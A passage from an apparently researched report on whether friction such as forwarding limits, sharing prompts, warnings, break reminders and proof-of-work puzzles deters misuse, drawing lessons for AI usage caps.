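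That last result depends partly on the model. In its basic form, nobody loses interest in a message, so it tends to reach everyone eventually and the limit mainly affects how long that takes. Melo and colleagues addressed this by giving messages a maximum lifetime. With a limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds was still seen by more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually infected nearly all of them. The model also makes the limit stricter than it is in practice, because it assumes a sharer can reach at most five groups, whereas a real user can forward the message again.

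### Why a limit stops some messages and only delays others

A simpler calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the dividing line falls. Suppose each sharer forwards a message to f chats with m other people in each, and each recipient shares it with probability s. On average, one sharer then produces

R = f × m × s

new sharers. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the message dies out. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs out of new people. The table takes m = 100, close to the median group size of 104 in the Uttar Pradesh data.

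| Forwarding limit | R if 1 recipient in 1,000 shares | R if 1 recipient in 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25.6 | 256 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Reducing the limit from 20 to five stops the less popular message but only slows the more popular one. The figures overstate R because few people forward a message as many times as the limit allows, and because groups share members. They also assume large groups. WhatsApp vice president Daniels wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90% of messages in Brazil were one-to-one and that most groups had about six people. In groups that small, even the more popular message has an R of about 0.25 under the limit of five. Public political groups are therefore close to a worst case for forwarding limits, although much of the campaigning happened in them.

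For content above the dividing line, the limit delays spread, which usually helps only if someone uses the extra time to publish a correction, warn the people in danger or stop the message itself. Without such a step, a false rumour still reaches the same people, but on Thursday instead of Monday. Delay alone can help when a rumour loses its effect after a certain date, as when a lie about a candidate arrives after the vote.

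Melo and colleagues identified a window at around 50 rounds, when many users had seen the message but few had shared it. They suggested that WhatsApp could disable forwarding for that message, or temporarily quarantine suspect users during elections. WhatsApp would first have to learn about the message from someone who can read it, such as a recipient who reports it.

Even with forwarding limits, fact-checkers may not have much time to respond. When the simulation used the real gaps between posts of the same image in India, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five, though the Indian data contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting. In Brazil, on the faster of the paper's timing assumptions, about half of users were infected within two days. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to infect 80%. A fact-checking team could respond within two weeks,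 and perhaps within two days, but responding within three hours would be very difficult.

### Can limits make messages more accurate?

Limits might also help by changing which messages people receive. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, studied this with a mathematical version of the children's game of telephone. A claim is either true (1) or false (0). Sources observe the answer imperfectly and pass it on, and at each step a message may flip from 1 to 0 with probability μ₁₀ or from 0 to 1 with probability μ₀₁. It may also be lost. If the correct answer is 1, the share of surviving messages that are still correct after t steps is

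X₁(t) = (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀Mᵗ) / (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀), where M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀

In the paper's example, the correct answer is 1, no message is lost, and messages flip only from 1 to 0, with a 15% chance at each step. The chance that a message is still correct after t steps is then 0.85ᵗ, which is 52% after four steps but only 44% after five. Since everyone hears from three others, the most distant sources are also the most numerous, and their errors outweigh the better information from nearby sources.

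Jackson and colleagues compared two remedies. A depth cap limits how many times people can relay a message, and a breadth cap limits how many people each person can send it to.

| Restriction | Correct messages received | Incorrect messages received | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 63 | 48% |
| Depth cap | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| Breadth cap | 19 | 12 | 61% |

The paper's drawing makes the breadth cap look better than it should, because it shows a favourable selection of surviving messages. With exactly two contacts per person, the formula gives an expected 16 correct messages and 15 incorrect ones, though the effect is in the same direction. Both caps also remove well over half of the correct messages, which matters if people need the information and not just a good ratio of correct to incorrect messages.

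The benefit depends on errors leaning in one direction. In general, incorrect messages can outnumber correct ones beyond

T = [ln(1/2) + ln(1 − μ_min/μ_max)] / ln M

steps, where μ_min and μ_max are the smaller and larger of the two flipping rates. With rates of 3% and 10%, T is about 7.5. If the rates are equal, T is infinite. Messages then become less informative with distance but remain right more often than wrong, and a cap is not needed to keep correct messages in the majority.

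Listeners who know exactly how often messages change can make up for long chains by hearing from more sources, although the number they need grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) proved in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* that this fails if listeners are even slightly uncertain about the rates. If most messages favour a claim, the claim may be right, or people may exaggerate in its favour, and a distant listener can't tell which. As the chains get longer, the amount a listener can learn from them falls towards zero, even with infinitely many sources.

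Jackson and colleagues recommend breadth caps for encrypted services because it may be impossible to trace a message's path on them. WhatsApp's counter partly solves that problem, and the 2020 rule works like a soft depth cap. But the counter stays with a message only while people forward it unaltered. Someone who retypes a rumour with a new detail creates a new message with a count of zero, so the rule misses the very kind of change the model describes. A fabricated photo is false from the start, so limiting how often people forward it reduces the number of copies without making the remaining ones more accurate.

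### Workarounds and evidence from the field

*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), the biggest study of the limits in practice, examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. It found that 59% of duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times did not carry the mark, which suggests that the forwarding counter misses many copies. The paper concluded that users could easily get around the restrictions and share media beyond the limits. Saving an image and sending it as a new message is enough, and people may do that without meaning to evade a rule.

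Organised campaigns can reach many people without relying on forwarding. When Melo and colleagues ran their 2019 simulation, WhatsApp's broadcast feature still let users send a message to 256 contacts at once. Poynter (2019) describes reports from Brazil's 2018 election that paid activists and supporters of Jair Bolsonaro may have sent false stories in bulk to illegally acquired lists of phone numbers. Tai Nalon, who directs the Brazilian fact-checking service Aos Fatos, wrote that they may also have used foreign SIM cards to evade WhatsApp's restrictions on spam. A forwarding limit does little against someone with many phone numbers and a list of recipients, because that person can message the recipients directly.

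Liu and colleagues also estimated that, after the limits came in, harmful messages in their 2023–24 data reached about five times as many people as normal ones and nearly twice as many as other viral messages. They reconstructed these figures from a sample they assumed covered about 2% of groups. They have no data from before the limits, so they can't show how much worse the spread would have been without them. Their estimates do suggest that chain length is a poor way to identify harm, since chains averaged 4.9 layers for misinformation and 4.8 for ordinary viral messages.

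Even a large fall in exposure might not change what people believe. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues ran an experiment that reduced some WhatsApp users' exposure to images and video on the app in the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. According to a summary of the experiment, those users saw fewer false rumours, but the effects on their beliefs and on political polarisation were limited. The intervention was stronger for each participant than a forwarding limit would be, but it lasted only weeks and left everyone else's WhatsApp unchanged. The experiment also couldn't measure rare events such as mob killings, which a rumour might cause without shifting average opinion.

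### A cap on messages that get no reply

In October 2025, Meta confirmed a test of a rule much closer to an AI usage cap. 9to5Mac reported that WhatsApp would set a monthly limit on messages to people who don't respond. Every message counts until the recipient replies, so three unanswered messages to someone met at a conference count as three toward the limit. The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025) added that Meta was testing undisclosed limits that varied by country and would warn users who were close to theirs.

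The cap on unanswered messages restricts the sender, whereas the forwarding limits restrict each person along the chain. It also separates spammers from busy people by whether recipients reply, so the company doesn't have to read any messages. Someone with hundreds of active conversations would barely use the allowance, while a spammer whom almost everyone ignores would exhaust it. A fraudster who gets replies would be harder to catch this way, and spammers can also evade this cap by using multiple accounts. For businesses, Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* describes a messaging limit that covers a whole portfolio, which can include several accounts and phone numbers. Meta announced the unanswered-message cap as a test, and the reports give no figures for its effect on spam.

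### Redistribution and production

Forwarding limits restrict sharing by many ordinary users, each of whom passes a message a little further, whereas a cap on an AI model restricts how much one user can produce. The results of WhatsApp's limits are therefore a poor guide to how much an AI cap would achieve.

The effect of a forwarding limit compounds as people pass a message on. Suppose a limit leads each person to forward a message to a quarter fewer people. In the fifth round of forwarding, 76% fewer people receive it than would have without the limit, since 0.75⁵ is about 0.24. If an AI provider cuts a fraudster's allowance by a quarter, the effect doesn't compound, and the fraudster produces only a quarter fewer messages.

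A chain of forwards also depends on many people who have little at stake, and it ends when they don't bother to pass the message on. But someone who misuses AI professionally has money to gain, so friction that discourages most forwarders could have almost no effect on them.

The point about delay does apply to AI, and providers can make better use of the time. WhatsApp can't read messages, so it has to wait for someone to report one. An AI provider can usually run classifiers on an account's requests and the answers, and investigate the account, while a cap slows it down. WhatsApp's 2020 rule is also a working precedent for capping suspicious requests more tightly than ordinary ones, although an AI provider would identify them with classifiers rather than by how many times a message had been forwarded.

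AI models also weaken forwarding limits. A campaign can have a model write a different version of the same rumour for every chat, and each version starts with a forward count of zero. A usage cap on the model could slow this if the campaign needs more versions than the cap allows.

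## Do prompts, pauses and warnings change behaviour?

A prompt or warning prevents harm only when it changes someone's mind, which should happen more often with people acting on impulse than with people who have already decided what to do. A user who types an insult in anger may drop it when a box asks whether to send it, but a user who has spent a week planning a fraud will dismiss the box.

The same obstacle can deter some people and lead others to work around it. After the UK introduced age checks for online pornography, some participants in *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses* said they watched less because it felt like "too much effort", while others found ways around the checks. Researchers can't observe intention directly, so they have to infer it from what people do after the interruption.

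### A prompt before an offensive reply

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt on Twitter (now X), where all three worked at the time. For six weeks in early 2021, an algorithm scored English-language replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time a user tried to send a reply that scored above a threshold, Twitter randomly assigned that user to see prompts or not. The prompt displayed the draft and let the user send, edit or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

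The experiment included 219,052 users. Those in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's average of 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt did not make them leave conversations.

People sent most of the prompted replies (69%) unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the original drafts and found that 37 were less offensive and three were more so. The other 60 were about as offensive, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word. If the algorithm misses words disguised with asterisks, the 6.4% figure slightly overstates the improvement.

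Users cancelled or cleaned up about one in six prompted replies, but offensive replies fell by only 6.4%. The likely reason is that most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. By the paper's figures, the average user in the prompt group sent 5.80 offensive replies but wrote only 1.94 that qualified for a prompt. Removing a sixth of those 1.94 means about 0.32 fewer offensive replies per user. Users in the prompt group also wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying replies. Together, that makes 0.44, close to the measured drop of 0.40. On this estimate, roughly a quarter of the reduction came from people holding back later, without a prompt in front of them.

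That restraint grew over the six weeks. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users in the prompt group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The paper's discussion gives 20% for the last figure, but its table supports 12.9%. The experiment did not follow users beyond six weeks, so we don't know whether the restraint lasted.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who post in the heat of the moment and regret it. Their results only partly support this explanation. If the prompt had prevented regrettable posts, users should have deleted fewer tweets afterwards, but deletions didn't fall. Habitual offenders, who saw five or more prompts during the experiment, also cancelled 11% of the time at their first prompt, the same rate as users who saw only one. Someone who often posts abuse may just be impulsive often, so frequency is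 a poor sign that the abuse is deliberate.

The experiment measured replies on Twitter only. A user who cancelled an insult could have sent it privately or posted it on another site, and it would still appear in the results as prevented.

### Slowing down the sharing of news

Twitter's prompt targeted replies that looked offensive, but an earlier change affected sharing in general. On 20 October 2020, Twitter began encouraging users who pressed the retweet button to add a comment of their own. It hoped the extra step would make people think and so slow misinformation before the US presidential election.

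*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) studied the change using more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, with a drop of about 20% for liberal outlets but only 5% for conservative ones. They fell no more for outlets with a poor record for accuracy than for others, so the friction reduced sharing without shifting it towards more accurate outlets.

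This is probably because conservative users ignored the prompt more often. Ershov and Morales also found that college football teams in mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams in Democratic ones, even though the teams' tweets have little to do with politics. A prompt that treats all content alike mainly deters people who dislike an extra step, who are not necessarily the people sharing falsehoods.

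Twitter made the change for everyone at once, so there was no randomised control group, and the election could also have affected sharing. Some users may have shared the same stories with a comment attached, which a count of retweets would miss. But traffic from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, which suggests a real drop in exposure. Twitter restored the old button before the end of the year, so the effect had little time to fade.

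A prompt can work better if it asks about accuracy. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) showed 501 American participants 24 political headlines, half of them false. They rated how likely they were to share each one on a scale from 1 to 6. One group first had to write how they knew each headline was true or false.

| | Control group | Group that explained |
|---|---|---|
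| True headlines, average rating | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False headlines, average rating | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False headlines seen for the first time | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False headlines seen earlier in the study | 2.07 | 1.85 |

Explaining made people less willing to share false headlines and did not change their willingness to share true ones. The benefit was about half as large for false headlines they had already seen once. Fazio suggests that repetition may make a claim seem truer, which would make explaining less effective.

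The task combined a pause with a question about truth, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a single sitting, it measured what people said they would share, although other research has found that headlines people say they would share also spread more on Twitter. Writing an explanation for every post would be far more tedious than one extra click, and real users might stop sharing or type nonsense.

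In a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks, a confirmation click, a prompt to consider the content carefully, and a message that made people aware of misinformation. The awareness message worked best, reducing the sharing of false news while increasing the sharing of true news. Since a confirmation click is close to pure friction, this result also suggests that what a prompt makes people think about matters more than the delay.

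### Why friction needs learning to improve quality

In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) explored the same question with a simulation of 1,000 users. Each user has a feed of the 15 most recent posts by accounts they follow. When a user acts, they are equally likely to write a new post or share one from their feed.

Every post has a quality q and an engagement value e, both between 0 and 1. Quality stands for something like accuracy, and engagement for how appealing the post looks. The model draws the two independently, so an appealing post is no more likely to be accurate than a dull one. At first, users choose what to share according to appeal:

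P(share post m) = e(m) / (sum of e over the feed)

Friction has probability f of stopping a user from sharing. A user it has stopped at least once may have learned from the experience. On each later share, that user has probability ℓ of choosing by quality instead of appeal, which replaces e with q in the formula.

Without learning, friction reduced the number of shares but did not change average quality. When friction blocked a tenth of attempts to share (f = 0.1) and was combined with learning, average quality rose to about 0.41 for ℓ = 0.5 and 0.47 for ℓ = 1, the latter more than a third above the level without learning. Raising f above 0.1 did not improve average quality further.

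A short calculation, which is not in the paper, explains these results. The model draws the quality of new posts from the density 2(1 − q), which has a mean of 1/3. Choosing by appeal ignores quality, so the posts people share also average about 1/3, and blocking some of them at random changes nothing. If a user instead chooses by quality from a large set of new posts, the expected quality of the choice is

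E[q²] / E[q] = (1/6) / (1/3) = 1/2

A little friction is enough because a user needs to be stopped only once to start learning. If each attempt to share has a 10% chance of being stopped (f = 0.1), the chance of being stopped at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which passes 90% at the 22nd attempt. From then on, extra friction mostly blocks people who would have chosen well.

The simulation assumes that people learn something from friction, and only an experiment could show whether they do. Jahn and colleagues propose testing quizzes about a platform's rules. The simulated users share bad content because it looks appealing, not because they want to spread it, so the model describes careless people better than propagandists.

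An AI usage cap applies regardless of content, like the simulation's friction without learning, so it has no obvious way to reduce the harmful share of outputs. That share could rise if honest users give up more readily than misusers do.

### Warnings to people seeking illegal material

In experiments, many people who go looking for illegal sexual images turn back when they see a warning. A team of mostly Australian criminologists tested this with fake websites. In two of the experiments, they put a fake advertisement for pornography on a fitness website they ran for young men. Visitors who clicked on it, unaware that they were in an experiment, went either straight to the pornography site's landing page or to a randomly chosen warning, which they could dismiss. The researchers then counted how many tried to enter the site.

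The first experiment, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), advertised "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the "barely legal" theme again and compared threatening warnings with offers of help.

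| Experiment | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2021 paper | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Picture-upload site, 2022 paper | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| "Barely legal" site, 2024 paper | 474 | about 75% | 35–47% |

In the 2021 paper, the most effective warnings mentioned that police can trace a visitor's network address or that the material may be illegal. Warnings about harm to viewers or to victims worked less well. In the 2024 paper, messages offering therapeutic help also worked. Pictures and animation did not measurably improve the warnings in either later experiment, so a provider could use plain text.

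In the picture-upload experiment, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text-only warning continued to the landing page, and 76 of those (78%) tried to enter. The figure was 80% for the animated warning and 64% for the controls who reached the same page. The warning seems to have turned away many of the less committed visitors and left a more determined group, which fits the distinction between impulse and settled intention.

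CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention programmes, rates these warnings "Effective", meaning they are likely to achieve the intended result. However, the experiments measured only whether someone tried to enter one website on one occasion, and anyone who turned back could have found another site a minute later. Nobody uploaded a picture, so it is unclear how many of those who clicked "enter" would have done so. Participants came across the advertisement on a fitness site, so some may have been curious rather than determined.

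In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, an interview study of people who had already offended, most participants said they had never seen a warning. Those who had seen one closed the page or ignored it, including one who said, "I carried on." This is weak evidence against warnings, because anyone a warning had stopped early would not have been in the study. But it supports the idea that warnings have little effect on people who have made up their minds.

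The wording of a warning also matters for AI providers that rely on their terms of service. Epstein and Zankich (2022), in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, asked 1,500 people to admit to inappropriate behaviour after seeing different notices or none. People disclosed less after strong warnings than after weak ones, and requiring a click increased the effect of both. A commonly used terms-of-service warning had no effect. The study concerned people protecting their own privacy, so its findings may not apply to people tempted to harm others.

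Warnings may also work better on potential victims than on potential offenders. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial on a real online communication platform. Messages about sexual grooming reduced risky behaviour among high-risk women but had no effect on men. In part of the platform, the reduction lasted as long as 12 weeks.

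### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

A much larger field test took place on Pornhub. From early 2021, UK users who entered a search term associated with sexual images of children saw a warning that the material was illegal and a link to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, the site began showing a chatbot called reThink alongside the warning. It gave prewritten answers and directed people to the same service.

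Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings up to August 2023. In one year of detailed data, 2.18 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of those triggered only one. Only 5,637 sessions seemed unaffected by repeated warnings. Sessions with the most warnings also had the highest proportion of searches that triggered one, which suggests those users had come to make such searches.

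The 82% is more of an upper limit on the warning's success rate than an estimate of it. Each session follows a browser cookie, so someone who searches once a day in a private window could appear as a new session each time, with a single warning in each. Other people might have searched only once even without a warning, and some of the search terms were ambiguous. Pornhub also returned no such material, so users had little reason to search there again.

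Switching the chatbot on and off gives better evidence about its effect, although the comparison was not randomised. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of searches triggered the warning. In July 2022, with the chatbot added, the rate was 0.080%, about a fifth lower. It rose to 0.0875% in July 2023, when the site turned the chatbot off. An effective chatbot would produce this pattern, but the months were a year apart and the site had changed the warning's wording twice shortly before July 2023. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate did not differ significantly from the original period with the warning alone, though there was little data for that comparison.

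Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for information and led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that reThink had probably prompted. Some callers wanted counselling, while others were afraid of arrest or wanted staff to remove the warning. Reaching even a few people could be worthwhile, because one person who stops offending may spare several children, but any benefit would have to come mostly from deterring searches.

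Scanlan and colleagues could not measure displacement because they had no data from before the first warning and could not see whether people moved to other websites or the dark web. Sessions that began with a suspect search usually continued with other videos on Pornhub, which makes an immediate move elsewhere less likely. But the person could have searched another site later or in a different window.

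### Police advertisements against attacks for hire

A "booter" is an illegal service that carries out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay a few tens of dollars a month and need no technical skill. Someone who misuses an AI model may likewise depend on it for skills they lack. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) studied how police action affected the booter market.

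From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements targeting young men in the UK who searched for booters, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. The researchers compared this campaign with arrests, which reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and with the FBI's removal of booter infrastructure at the end of 2018, which suppressed the market for months.

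The University of Cambridge's *prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* reports that the messaging "appeared to dramatically decrease the numbers of new people getting involved", but might not work for people already involved. The advertisements reached people while they were still looking for a service, before they had paid for one or made it a habit. AI providers have a similar opportunity when a new account makes its first suspicious request.

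The claim about newcomers is an inference, because records of attacks don't identify the customers who ordered them. The campaign was not a randomised trial, and people who found booters through friends or gaming forums may never have seen the advertisements. Attacks could have fallen because would-be customers gave up or because they found another way to cause trouble.

Changing who uses a harmful service may be a realistic goal even if the service survives. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), which reports on later police takedowns, argues that it would be "a win" if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals. Warnings to AI users could have a similar result. They would mostly deter casual misusers, and the remaining misuse would come from people whom only stronger safeguards could stop.

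### Why repeated warnings wear off

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it many times. A person who has often clicked through a warning when nothing harmful was happening may stop reading it. Several of the studies above show signs of this. On Twitter, the more prompts users had seen, the more likely they were to send a reply unchanged. On Pornhub, the effect of reThink declined most clearly after the first three months.

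These declines have other possible explanations. Katsaros and colleagues note that prompted users may have started to censor themselves. Their remaining offensive drafts would then be the ones they most wanted to send, so the prompt would seem to become less effective even if they still read it carefully. On Pornhub, the people who were easiest to persuade may have stopped searching early, leaving the more persistent ones to see later warnings.

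Changing a warning's appearance may help keep people from getting used to it. Katsaros and colleagues and Scanlan and colleagues both recommend it, and some interviewees in *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* wanted to change their own block messages to avoid becoming "numb" to them. None of these studies compared a changing warning with a fixed one over a long period. Showing fewer warnings is another option, and it suits AI providers whose classifiers can single out suspicious requests.

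AI agents make habituation a practical problem because they can prompt users for permission many times an hour, for example before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. The company linked this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A careful user who refuses only those five approves 99.5%. Another user might refuse 70 requests because the agent chose the wrong file, yet approve all five dangerous ones. That user approves only 93% but is far less safe. A better test of attention would insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many people approve them.

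Permission requests also do little against misuse by the account holder. They protect users from an agent's mistakes and from prompt injections, but someone using an agent to break into a company's network wants it to continue and will approve the next step.

### Break reminders and session limits

Some chatbots interrupt people based on how long they have been talking, regardless of what they have said. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. It gave no figures for their effect when it announced them.

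California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the same interval that the companion is not human, but it doesn't have to suggest a break.

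A session limit is stricter because the user can't dismiss it. In late 2025, Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, temporarily limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chat for them.

A company could test break reminders as Twitter tested its prompt, by showing them to a random half of users and comparing how long each group continues. California requires the reminders for minors, so a company could not legally withhold them, but it could compare different wordings or shorter intervals. The studies of other warnings suggest that an identical message every three hours would become less effective for heavy users, who see it most.

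These measures aim to protect the person using the chatbot, and they would rarely stop that person from harming someone else. Misuse that needs only one output can be over in minutes, long before a three-hour reminder appears. A two-hour daily limit would restrict a young user who wanted to produce abusive messages all day, but only if the company knew the user's age.

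## Does raising the cost of each attempt stop attackers?

People who ignore warnings may still stop if an attack no longer pays, which is the idea behind cost-raising measures such as fees and computing puzzles. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker c, succeeds with probability p and brings in v when it succeeds. An attempt then earns pv − c on average, so an attacker who cares only about money stops when

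c > pv

The right-hand side can be very small for spam. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) used newspaper reports to estimate that about 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale. The table compares two kinds of spam with a hypothetical fraud in which someone writes a tailored email to a company's finance department.

| Attack | Chance of success per email | Gain per success | Break-even cost per email |
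|---|---|---|---|
| Spam for goods with a small profit margin | 0.003% | $1.67 | 0.005 cents |
| Spam for mortgage leads | 0.003% | $50 | 0.15 cents |
| Tailored fraud against a company | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |

A charge of one cent per email would stop a mortgage spammer but not a fraudster. The spammer sends about 33,000 emails for each $50 lead, and would have to pay about $330 to send them. The fraudster needs 1,000 emails on average to gain $50,000, and would pay only $10. To deter the fraudster, the charge would have to exceed $50 per email, and hardly anyone would send ordinary email at that price.

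Attackers can also respond to a charge by choosing their targets more carefully, which raises p, or by going after larger sums, which raises v. A charge may therefore reduce the number of attacks much more than the damage. Where the motive is spite or sexual interest, v is whatever the result is worth to the attacker, and someone who wants one fake image of a classmate may well pay a few dollars for it.

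The condition also assumes that the attacker bears the cost. If someone pays with a stolen card or uses a stolen computer, c may be close to zero however high the charge is.

### Puzzles as postage

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that an email sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. They chose computing time over money because they didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a stamp. This approach later became known as proof of work.

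Dwork and Naor called the puzzle a pricing function. It must take moderate effort to solve but very little to check, and solving many puzzles together must take almost as much effort as solving them one at a time. In their example, a puzzle takes 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. A computer running all day could then send at most 8,640 messages.

The sender's program combines the message m, the time t and the recipient's address d. It shortens them with a hash function h, which turns any text into a number of fixed length that is hard to predict. It then computes

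y = f(h(m, t, d))

where f is the pricing function, and sends y along with the message. The recipient's program checks y and discards the message if y is wrong or the time is too old. Because the address is part of the input, a spammer has to solve a new puzzle for every recipient.

Their simplest pricing function uses square roots in modular arithmetic. Given a number x and a large prime q, the sender must find a y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by q. With q = 23 and x = 13, one answer is y = 6, because 36 = 23 + 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes at least about log₂ q by any known method, or roughly 1,000 if q is 1,024 bits long. In Hashcash, a better-known scheme that Back invented independently, the sender must find a string whose hash begins with k binary zeros. This takes about 2ᵏ tries, so each extra zero doubles the work.

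Dwork and Naor proposed letting recipients exempt their frequent correspondents from solving puzzles. A central authority would also hold a secret shortcut for solving puzzles quickly, and legitimate bulk senders could pay the authority to use it for them.

### Why puzzles would not have stopped spam

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would need to be if every email carried one. They exempted mailing lists, which they put at about 40% of non-spam email, and estimated that the average computer sent 60 other legitimate emails a day.

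Laurie and Clayton first supposed that spammers buy their own computers. A computer, its electricity and its connection cost about $1 a day in 2004, and a spammer running 100 of them might want to earn another $1 a day from each. Advertisers were then paying about 0.005 cents per email, so a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per email would have been enough to make the business unattractive. But puzzles would make spam scarcer, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents. A computer could then earn the necessary $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take more than 43 seconds to keep spammers below that number.

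They thought spammers were more likely to take over other people's computers. The owners would then pay for the hardware and electricity, and might not notice a program that ran only when the computer was idle. The puzzles would cost the spammer almost nothing, so their only effect would be to limit how many emails each computer could send in a day. With a million hijacked computers, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each one to 250 emails a day.

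| | Bought computers | A million hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a day per computer | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers over the limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The margin in the first column is 8 rather than 33 because spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times faster than the ones honest people already own. The last row comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The share of customers affected is larger when measured hourly, because spammers can run their computers around the clock while many honest users send a day's email in a short burst. When Laurie and Clayton compared hourly rates, they found that the puzzles would have delayed 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

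The number of hijacked computers was a guess based on virus outbreaks, and the prices are more than twenty years old. Faster computers do not make the scheme work, though, because spammers and honest senders both have them. The scheme depends on how much more computing spammers need than honest senders, and Laurie and Clayton wanted that gap to be many orders of magnitude. Clayton had not changed his mind by 2018. He wrote that the method would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam", in a mailing-list message quoted in Horsfall's *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018).

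Laurie and Clayton's calculation is evidence against requiring a puzzle for every email, but Dwork and Naor's exemptions would spare many honest senders. Laurie and Clayton expected schemes with exemptions to be very complex and fragile. An AI provider might find exemptions easier to manage, because it already records each customer's use and payments. It could charge only new or suspicious accounts extra.

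### Puzzles against AI web scrapers

Proof of work has recently returned as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Duke University Libraries' online catalogue normally received about one request a second, but more than 40 a second when scrapers overwhelmed it. The scrapers used thousands of network addresses, so they were hard to block by address. In June 2025 the library began using Anubis, a free program that gives a visitor's browser a hashcash-style puzzle to solve before showing the page.

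Under the break-even condition, Anubis should hardly matter. Its default puzzle takes about 2¹⁶ (65,536) hashes to solve, and a solution gives a week's access to the site. Ormandy, a security researcher, measured a free rented computer at about 2²¹ hashes a second in a critical post titled *Anubis*. At that speed, the computer would solve one puzzle in 1/32 of a second. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 websites used Anubis, one for each star on the project's GitHub page, and calculated that the computer could solve a week's puzzles for all of them in about six minutes. Meanwhile, people with old phones or unusual browsers complained that they couldn't get in.

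Yet websites that installed Anubis saw less scraping. Duke's sites responded much faster. In the discussion *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the Finnish publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi reported 60–70% less traffic and no complaints from blocked visitors. Duke attributes the drop in scraping to the puzzle running in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which scrapers tend not to run. The scrapers failed mainly because their operators hadn't written the software needed to run the puzzle, rather than because of the amount of computation it required.

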